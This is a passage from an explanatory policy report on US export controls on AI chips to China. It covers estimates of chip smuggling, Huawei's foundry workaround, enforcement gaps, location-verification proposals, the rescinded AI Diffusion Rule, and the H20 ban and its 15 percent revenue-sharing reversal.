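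These are old shipments. If the allegations are true, Earthmade's servers had been in China for at least two years by the time of the arrest, and the Los Angeles exporters operated for almost three years before they were charged. An arrest does not bring back the chips, and it is weak evidence of who is shipping them now.

### How many chips

In June 2025, CNAS published the first detailed estimate of how many chips are smuggled. Its researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They simulated the two routes described above, shell companies and cloud fronts, many times with different guesses for the number of fronts and the size of their orders. They based these guesses on reported cases where they could find any.

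CNAS also searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have good reason to exaggerate, and several could be advertising the same servers.

In April 2026, Epoch AI put its median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents. It is 90 percent confident that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit processing speed, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half.

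Half of Epoch AI's method starts outside China, with chips that left the legitimate supply chain. Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

In a rough calculation, the estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators are assumed to catch. If three quarters of the Super Micro chips went to China, along with half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all of those in the smaller cases, the reported cases add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Counting only 80 percent of these, Epoch AI's typical allowance for inaccurate reporting, gives about 150,000. If journalists and investigators catch a quarter of all smuggling, the true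 total is about 600,000. It is about 190,000 if they catch 80 percent and 1.5 million if they catch 10 percent.

Epoch AI's full simulation of this half gives a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25 percent after looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives the upper limit as 80 percent in one place and 60 percent in another.

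Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the H100-equivalents on the list of cases. At the time, neither allegation had led to a conviction, and the Megaspeed figure came from comparing import records with an inventory.

The other half of the method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024 and, for most of the period, between about 200 and 12,000 chips per seller per year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports without a broker. The resulting median is 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but the upper end of the range is 2.3 million because nobody knows whether the biggest sellers are typical.

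The published range comes from averaging the two calculations and is narrower than the range from either one. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. Averaging can reasonably narrow the range if the calculations go wrong for different reasons, but these two share some evidence because several of the brokers appear on both lists.

Epoch AI compared its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

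| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100-equivalents (median and 90 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the later ones draw on CNAS's work. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modeled its count of sellers on CNAS's work. The later estimates do add evidence of newer chips. Epoch AI thinks Blackwell chips made up about half of what smugglers moved in 2025, which is why its total in H100-equivalents is so much higher than the number of chips.

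Smuggling also seems to have risen when the rules tightened. The Financial Times reported that sellers in China sold more than $1 billion of banned chips between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20.

If the median is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the H20s Nvidia had sold there legally amounted to 220,000 H100-equivalents, and the smuggled chips would have three times their total processing speed. This comparison slightly overstates the smuggled chips' advantage, because the H20 is better at running models than its processing speed suggests. These figures make it hard to argue that the controls kept Nvidia's best products out of China.

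Supporters of the controls can argue from the same numbers that, despite extensive smuggling, the controls leave Chinese companies with far less computing power than they would have bought in an open market. The median estimate is only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, so China's total, including smuggled chips, would be about 9 percent. Smugglers also charge a heavy premium.

### The chips that TSMC made for Huawei

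None of these estimates includes the chips that Huawei obtained by deceiving TSMC. Huawei used a front company to get TSMC to make dies for its Ascend AI processors despite the restrictions of 2020. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, blames TSMC's weak checks on its end customers.

In October 2024, TSMC told the US government about a possible violation. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a fine of $1 billion or more, according to CNAS. The Congressional Research Service notes that in May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls and warned that anyone using them would also be in violation.

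This route can supply chips on a larger scale than smuggling. A smuggler has to find, buy and hide each server, while a front company with a foundry contract can order dies by the wafer, made to Huawei's own design, and receive them as an ordinary delivery. A customs officer comparing the shipment with its papers would notice nothing odd, because the front company lies about who designed the chip and what it is for.

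BIS responded in January 2025 with the due-diligence rule for foundries, which requires them to presume that an advanced chip is controlled. Before the rule, a foundry could more easily rely on a customer's description of a chip. An unknown company ordering large AI dies would now have trouble rebutting the presumption, because BIS has not approved it as a designer and its chips would probably exceed the limit of 30 billion transistors. The transistor limit is useful because it depends on the physical chip, which the packaging company also handles, rather than on the customer's description.

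The rule still relies on BIS to judge designers correctly, since an approved designer could pass along a design for someone else. It also does nothing about production inside China. The Research Service reports that some experts say Huawei made Ascend chips at Chinese factories that officials knew of but never put on the Entity List.

### Enforcement

American law makes it difficult to hold manufacturers responsible for smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them. When a transaction shows warning signs, the seller must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. But a seller that asks and receives convincing false papers has usually done what the law requires. According to Patel, Nvidia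 says that it complies with the rules and cannot see where its hardware goes once it leaves authorized channels.

The foreign reseller is also liable, because the controls apply to the goods wherever they go. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but arresting someone requires an indictment and often an extradition, and obtaining company records abroad requires a foreign government's help.

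BIS has few resources for this work. CNAS calculated in 2025 that the smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit, while BIS spent $55 million a year on enforcing all export controls. The whole agency had a budget of $191 million. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would be enough, and they also criticize the agency's outdated technology. The Research Service reports that BIS has had trouble inspecting license holders in China.

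CNAS proposes to make up for some of this by paying informants. Congress could reward people who report violations, as it does for securities fraud. Whistleblower cases in that field have led to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Large smuggling schemes need forwarders, accountants and warehouse workers, any of whom might report the scheme for a legal reward rather than risk prison. Senators from both parties introduced a bill along these lines in April 2025.

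Completed cases can bring large penalties. Cadence, an American chip-design software maker, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million for selling its products to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021, according to the Research Service. CNAS thinks that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. A fine of that size might deter a company with assets in the United States, but it matters much less to a shell company that closes after a few shipments.

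Avellar and Grunewald rate inspection visits to data centers as highly effective but would reserve them for risky exports because they take a lot of labor. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there. BIS has records of what exporters shipped, but its general record-keeping rules do not require data centers to keep inventories. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case, which had labels and serial numbers, were allegedly meant to fool inspectors on such visits. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, in addition to reading its labels.

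One of their less familiar ideas is to ask a data center, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips. A company that still has its chips would lose the use of those few for a while, but one that has sold them to China would have to get those particular chips back, which is much harder than staging a room to fool an inspector.

### Chips that report their location

All these methods require someone to check on the chips. As an alternative, CNAS recommends software that would let owners use evidence from their chips to prove that the chips are not in China, and suggests that BIS make such proof a condition of export licenses.

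The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered. The delay shows how far away it can be at most, because signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of delay therefore allows for up to 100 kilometers. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 20 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 2,000 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds, and a smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up.

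A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the host computer's software, its network card and the internet all add unpredictable delays. The verifier has to allow for these or it will accuse honest owners, but each extra millisecond of allowance lets a smuggled chip be another 100 kilometers of cable away without being detected. In their simulations, honest replies over ordinary 5G varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide nearly 4,000 kilometers. They propose building a radio into the chip's package and connecting it to a special low-delay 5G cell at each data center. In a simulation with a single device, this reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometers, but they have not built the system.

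Most export checks do not need such precision. Malaysia is far enough from China's main cities that a fairly crude test over wired connections could distinguish between them. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective and unintrusive, and think they could be in use within about a year, since chips can already sign messages. Their main reservation is that the method cannot track chips in transit, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond. A smuggled chip could also be kept offline. That would be suspicious, but BIS would still have to investigate.

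Some designs also disable the chip. Rajaraman and colleagues propose a scheme in which each successful check permits the chip to run for a short time, and the chip stops when that permission expires. Such hardware is much further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

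Nvidia already offers customers a simpler, optional service that reports the condition of their chips. It is of little use against smugglers because the operator installs the reporting software and can remove it.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for advanced AI chips. The bill as drafted allows checks through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Smugglers already produce false statements about where chips are, so a law that companies could satisfy with statements alone would add little.

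The chip industry's association, SIA, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, disputes that they may be infeasible. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account. Location checks are new and untested as a tool of export control, but that is a reason to run a trial, and CNAS's suggestion of using license conditions would let BIS start with a limited number of chips.

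Nvidia has publicly objected mostly on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that back doors and kill switches in chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. This is a serious argument against hardware that can shut a chip down remotely, because an attacker who took over the system could stop a hospital's or a bank's computers. The argument is weaker against a check that only measures distance, but customers may not believe that the chip can do nothing else. The Chinese government raised security concerns about the H20 that same summer, and buyers elsewhere could have similar doubts about a product that reports to an American agency.

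The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security measures that the Senate was considering for the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act may be one of the three. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

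## The plan for worldwide licensing and its abandonment, January to May 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to limit the number of AI chips exported to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions for close allies, small orders and approved data centers. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

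BIS had previously concentrated on keeping even small numbers of chips away from China and a few dozen other countries. Elsewhere, a buyer without a Chinese parent company could generally order as many as it could pay for. BIS worried that this allowed diversion, since Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It also worried that a company could build a cluster in a country with weak safeguards and train the most advanced models there, which others might then steal or misuse.

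BIS tried to ration chips by country and by buyer rather than stop foreign sales altogether. Its stated reasons were that American AI companies might need large clusters abroad and that foreign companies could find uses for AI that American ones would miss.

### Three groups of countries

The most favored group was the United States and 18 others: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Italy. Companies based there could buy chips for use within the group without a license. They had to certify, among other things, that they would not let companies from outside the group rent enough computing power to train a top model. The presumption of denial stayed in place for China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

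Every other country fell into a middle group, which included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would normally approve licenses for a country in this group until the chips licensed there reached a combined TPP of 790 million, and would then refuse further licenses. The limit was meant to last through 2027.

For Malaysia, say, the limit in H100s would have been:

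790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

Malaysian buyers would have reached the limit at roughly 20,000 of the newer B200 chips, each of which counts as about two and a half H100s. The Malaysian government could have doubled the limit by giving the United States satisfactory security assurances.

Two kinds of buyers could get chips outside the national limit. A company making small orders could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license if it bought directly from the exporter rather than through a distributor. Data-center operators could apply for approval, which required them to meet standards for security, staff vetting and reporting.

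An approved operator from the favored group could build in any country outside the arms-embargoed group and Macau. It could place at most 25 percent of its computing power outside the favored countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Malaysia. Operators from the middle group needed approval for each country and had a separate limit that rose every few months.

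| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, through 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same country with security assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One approved national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The last two limits were per company, and BIS did not count chips covered by them toward the national total. Three approved operators in Malaysia could have had almost a million H100s between them in 2027. The 50,000-chip limit therefore applied to buyers without approval. BIS set the operators' limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

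### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first American export control on AI models themselves. It required a license to export the weights of a closed model, one whose weights the developer has not published, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, this was about twice the number used to train the most advanced models at the time. License applications for countries outside the favored group faced a presumption of denial. BIS reasoned that a thief needs to succeed only once, because stolen weights can be copied without limit.

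A middle-group country that put its whole allowance of 49,900 H100s into one cluster could have trained a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months. This rough estimate assumes that each H100 sustains 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed in training, or about 400 trillion operations per second. But BIS expected the leading developers to have moved well beyond the threshold by 2027.

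The control did not cover published weights or closed models less capable than the best published model. If a Chinese company had published a better model, the United States would have stopped controlling every American closed model it surpassed. The rule also left people abroad free to use American models over the internet.

The Trump administration dropped this control with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, but later restricted foreign users' access to models, which the rule had left open. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

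### The case for the rule and the objections

The smuggling cases are probably the best argument for the rule. Orders as large as those alleged in the Super Micro case would have far exceeded the small-order exemption, so the seller would have needed a license or an approved customer. The buyer could have lied in its application too, but officials would have seen the order before the servers shipped, and the national limit would have limited how many chips could be diverted.

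The rule would have worked less well against shell companies that buy in small lots. The roughly 1,600 H100s in the ALX Solutions case would have fit within one buyer's exemption for one year. Because BIS planned to count only licensed chips toward a country's limit, 30 buyers each using its full exemption could have brought in about 51,000 H100s a year, more than the country's limit for the whole period. Each buyer had to certify that it was within its allowance, but a smuggler could lie. Exporters also had to notify BIS of shipments equivalent to more than about 200 H100s, which would at least have given investigators a record to check.

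Nvidia was the most prominent company to publicly oppose the rule, according to Kharon, a sanctions and trade risk firm. The industry complained mainly about the burden of complying. The law firm Perkins Coie called the rule's export controls and exceptions arguably the most complex that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had ever issued. BIS expected only about 800 more submissions, half the number of extra applications it had forecast for the 2022 rule, but that figure understates the work because sales under the exemptions also required certificates and reports. BIS, which already had too few people to investigate smuggling, would also have had to keep a running total of chip exports to each country in the middle group.

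Nvidia's argument that restrictions help its competitors also applied here, since a buyer that had reached a limit might turn to Huawei. The risk was probably modest in 2025, when China was not making enough AI chips for itself, but it would have grown with Chinese production.

Morrison Foerster reports that American allies and partners protested as well. The favored group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the same group as countries with no American security commitment. BIS had chosen the favored countries for their safeguards against diversion and for how likely their companies were to use AI in ways that served shared interests. As a result, a Polish company needed American approval for purchases that a German company could make freely. Defenders could reply that the limits were generous and that approved operators could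 exceed them, but this did not address the allies' complaint about their status.

The objections to the national limits seem stronger than those to licensing. Reviewing large orders from a few transit countries would have provided most of the benefit against smuggling, and BIS could have required such reviews without ranking US allies. The limits mainly served the other aim, keeping the largest clusters in trusted countries, and their value depended on how dangerous one thinks such a cluster would be in a country such as Switzerland or India.

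### The announcement of May 13, 2025

The Trump administration sided with the critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status." Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the Biden policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told his enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement but set no date for either.

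BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. The broadest concerned Huawei's Ascend chips and applied General Prohibition 10, a section of the EAR that forbids people to buy, use or service an item if they know that someone has violated the rules in connection with it. In this case, Huawei had violated the rules in developing the chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) summarized the guidance as making any use of Ascend chips, anywhere in the world, a violation. BIS had updated its press release by May 16, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The version on the BIS website mentions only "the risks" of using Chinese chips.

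Another document covered the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. A seller or cloud provider might need a license if it knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could also put a foreign company on the Entity List for this kind of work even if it had broken no export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The remaining document listed warning signs of diversion and recommended checks on customers.

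These documents burdened honest buyers much less than the AI Diffusion Rule would have, because they required no license for ordinary sales to most countries. But sellers still had to detect false paperwork themselves, and BIS gave up the advance notice of large orders that worldwide licensing would have provided.

### Agreements with the Gulf states

President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and his administration began to settle the largest foreign sales country by country. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle group under the Biden rule, announced large AI projects with American companies. The Emirati project was a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up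 to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

Even if a GB300 counts as only two and a half H100s, like the older B200, each company's share was equivalent to at least 87,500 H100s, well above the 49,900 that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed unapproved buyers in either country. But the rule would have allowed an approved operator about 100,000 by the end of 2025, so the quantities under the two policies were of the same order of magnitude.

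The greater difference was in how the government decided. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, any operator could read the conditions and apply. In a negotiated agreement, the government can adapt the safeguards to the buyer and also ask for something unrelated to security. In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, Jenner & Block expected that new chip restrictions might give the United States leverage in trade talks.

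In early 2026 the administration considered making that kind of bargain a general rule. It drafted a regulation that would again have required American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reported that even close allies would have had to invest in American data centers to buy large quantities. The draft was harsher on them than the Biden rule, which had largely spared them. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. *US abandons controversial AI chip rule demanding foreign investment* (2026) reported that officials were still working on a replacement, which would probably follow the Saudi and Emirati agreements.

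### A rule in force that nobody enforced

BIS announced in a May 2025 press release that it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, but the announcement did not legally repeal it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. For the year and a half in between, companies had to work out which parts of the rule still applied.

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and the Commerce Department had never submitted this one. The department replied that it had only described how it would use its discretion while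 preparing a repeal. GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final, but found that the order to enforcement staff was final because it suspended obligations for the whole industry and was not part of any formal process. GAO's decision had little practical effect because, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

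A more consequential dispute concerned the November 2023 license requirement for sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement from a section about buyers to one about destinations, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could no longer tell whether they needed a license to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia.

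Both readings had support in the press release. Kessler had told his staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the only text that still required a license for this sale was in a section the rule had rewritten. But the press release objected to "new requirements," and this requirement was more than a year older than the rule. It would also have been odd for an administration that promised to keep chips from adversaries to let Chinese companies buy them freely through subsidiaries abroad.

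The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the question on May 31, 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied, and that the enforcement pause did not cover sales to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, sellers could now face penalties even if they had not known they were breaking the rule. Crowell & Moring advised companies that might have made such sales to consider reporting themselves.

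BIS was more lenient toward data centers that already had the chips. It let "bona fide operators" who otherwise followed the rules keep using and servicing the chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt note that it did not define the term.

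## The H20: banned, allowed again and charged 15 percent, 2025

The second Trump administration tightened the controls on chips for China before it loosened them. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to companies based there. According to a Nvidia securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD's closest equivalent, the MI308, needed a license too.

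Unlike the published thresholds, the notice covered the fast memory and links that Nvidia had kept in the H20, so the company could not escape it by slowing the processor further. But like the letters of August 2022, the notice applied only to the companies that received it, and BIS did not change the thresholds in 3A090.

The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China, according to the filing as quoted by TipRanks. Each H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its fast links make it practical to combine thousands of them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that this had already happened. It wrote that the Chinese internet company Tencent had trained a large model in a data center containing H20s, probably in violation of existing limits on chips for Chinese supercomputers, as reported in Fidelity's *Nvidia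 faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The group made a similar accusation about DeepSeek's supercomputer, though DeepSeek is known for using H800s. Both accusations were inferences by an advocacy group, though they were consistent with the government's concern.

The news surprised investors. Press reports had just suggested that the administration would spare the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club, according to Data Center Dynamics. Nvidia's shares fell almost 7 percent in late trading when the company disclosed the requirement, Fortune (2025) reported.

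Nvidia first estimated the cost at up to $5.5 billion, but took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement stopped sales (Nvidia, 2025). AMD expected to lose up to $800 million, according to Evertiq's *AMD braces for potential $800 million hit from US export controls* (2025).

Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China in the following quarter and reversed $180 million of the charge. It also began planning another chip for China, the B30, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a Blackwell product with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

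### The reversal in July

In mid-July Nvidia and AMD announced that the government would let them resume sales. The government kept the license requirement, which AMD still described as a restriction a year later, but changed how it would answer applications. Officials began reviewing Nvidia's applications in late July and granted the first licenses in August.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the United States should keep its best chips from China but sell it weaker ones. Otherwise, he said, Huawei would have the whole Chinese market to itself and could use the income to compete abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that China was getting only Nvidia's "4th best" chip and that the aim was to keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology.

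Huang had argued more broadly for years that the controls encouraged Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, as Fortune (2025) reported. In May he blamed them for cutting Nvidia's share of the Chinese market nearly in half. Nvidia wanted to sell Blackwell chips in China as well as the H20. In August its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company was still asking the government to approve them, and that American technology could become the world standard if American companies were free to compete.

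The dependence that Lutnick described works mainly through software. Developers write AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a company that switches to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retest its code. If it can keep buying H20s, it can put that work off. Huawei then has fewer users to find faults in its software and fewer outside programmers who know how to use it.

Sacks's argument about market share depends on how many chips Huawei can make. An H20 takes a sale from Huawei only if Huawei had a chip to sell. In 2025 China was not producing enough AI chips to meet its own demand, so many H20s would probably have added to the country's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. The software argument holds even when Huawei has sold everything it can make. But Chinese companies had just learned from the April notice that Washington could cut off their supply within days,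 which gave them a strong reason to prepare for a switch whether or not sales resumed. The Congressional Research Service adds that Chinese policy already favors self-reliance and tends to displace foreign suppliers once domestic ones catch up.

Calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip also understated its value, because it could beat the banned H100 at running a model for a few users. Neither Sacks's argument nor Lutnick's addressed the supercomputer risk that the government had cited three months earlier.

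### Rare earths and Huang's lobbying

The trade talks with China may instead explain why the government allowed H20 sales again. In May the government told American makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses to sell to China. It withdrew that requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. Manufacturers need these magnets for electric motors and many weapons, and China dominates their production. Lutnick said the H20 was part of the same bargain. The Research Service also cites a Financial Times report that the administration held back other export controls on China to protect the talks.

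Lutnick's remark is strong evidence that trade played a part, since his department issues the licenses. But he also gave the dependence argument on the same day, so trade may not have been the only reason.

Huang's lobbying is harder to assess. The Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department started issuing H20 licenses in August after he met Trump. The timing suggests that he at least sped up the paperwork, since Nvidia had been waiting for several weeks. But the dinner in April had not prevented the license requirement, and in the summer AMD received the same permission on the same terms. All three motives probably mattered. The trade talks gave the administration a reason to reverse itself in July, and Sacks and Huang argued that the reversal would do the United States little harm.

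Opposition came from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on July 18, arguing that the H20 surpassed what Chinese companies could make and would substantially boost China's AI development. Five Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, sent their own letter ten days later.

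Some former officials objected mainly to the bargaining. The United States had previously refused to negotiate over export controls, and they thought trading a national security decision for magnets or money would end that practice. If China can win back one chip by withholding magnets, it has reason to withhold something else to get the next one. By August, China was reportedly asking the United States to relax its controls on HBM, which Huawei needed for its own AI chips. A supporter of the deal could answer that the administration had little choice, because American factories needed the magnets at once and the H20 was among the smaller concessions it could offer. But defending the deal as a concession made under pressure fits poorly with the claim that selling the chips was good policy in itself.

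### The 15 percent

Citing a person familiar with the matter, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported on August 10 that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China to secure the licenses. An American official anonymously confirmed the arrangement the next day, according to AP News' *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue* (2025). Trump then said publicly that he had asked Huang for 20 percent and that Huang had talked him down to 15.

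The government would receive $1,800 from each H20 that Nvidia sold for $12,000. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other deals, but the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out how it would work and its legal basis.

Officials spoke of a deal, but the companies described it more cautiously. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on August 27, Kress told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it. More than ten months after the announcement, there was still no regulation, and AMD used almost the same words in its quarterly report for the period to June 27, 2026.

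AMD's report states that "the terms of the licenses" for a later chip, the MI325, require an inspection in the United States, but it describes the 15 percent only as something officials said they expected. This suggests that the 15 percent was an informal understanding and not a written license condition, although the licenses themselves are not public.

Because the understanding was informal, shareholders could question why the companies were paying without a legal obligation, but the government could stop granting licenses if they refused. Both companies warned investors that the request might lead to litigation, and AMD added that it could raise the company's costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. A separate dispute concerns whether the government may charge for an export license at all.

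AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said on December 4, 2025, that the company had licenses for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the 15 percent charge if it shipped them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025).

### What the companies sold

When Kress spoke in late August, several of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licenses, but the company had not shipped them any H20s. She said Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in October if geopolitical problems eased, and more if orders came in. Nvidia left these sales out of its official forecast.

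That caution proved justified, as Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the August licenses, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its February 2026 annual report. That was 1 to 3 percent of what Kress had thought possible in a single quarter. At $12,000 each, it would be about 5,000 chips, with as much combined processing power as roughly 750 H100s. Smugglers are thought to have brought several hundred times that much processing power into China by the end of 2025.

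AMD started later than Nvidia but sold more. AMD (2025) reported no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter. In the fourth quarter it sold about $390 million of the chips there, more than six times Nvidia's total. AMD also reversed about $360 million of its earlier charge, which left a net loss of $440 million on the restrictions for the year.

The AMD sales are weak evidence of new demand. Su said customers had placed the orders in early 2025 and AMD shipped the chips once it had a license, Sun (2026) reported. She forecast only another $100 million for the first quarter of 2026 and thought it prudent not to count on anything beyond that.

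The 15 percent share would have come to the following amounts:

| | Sales in China | 15 percent share |
|---|---|---|
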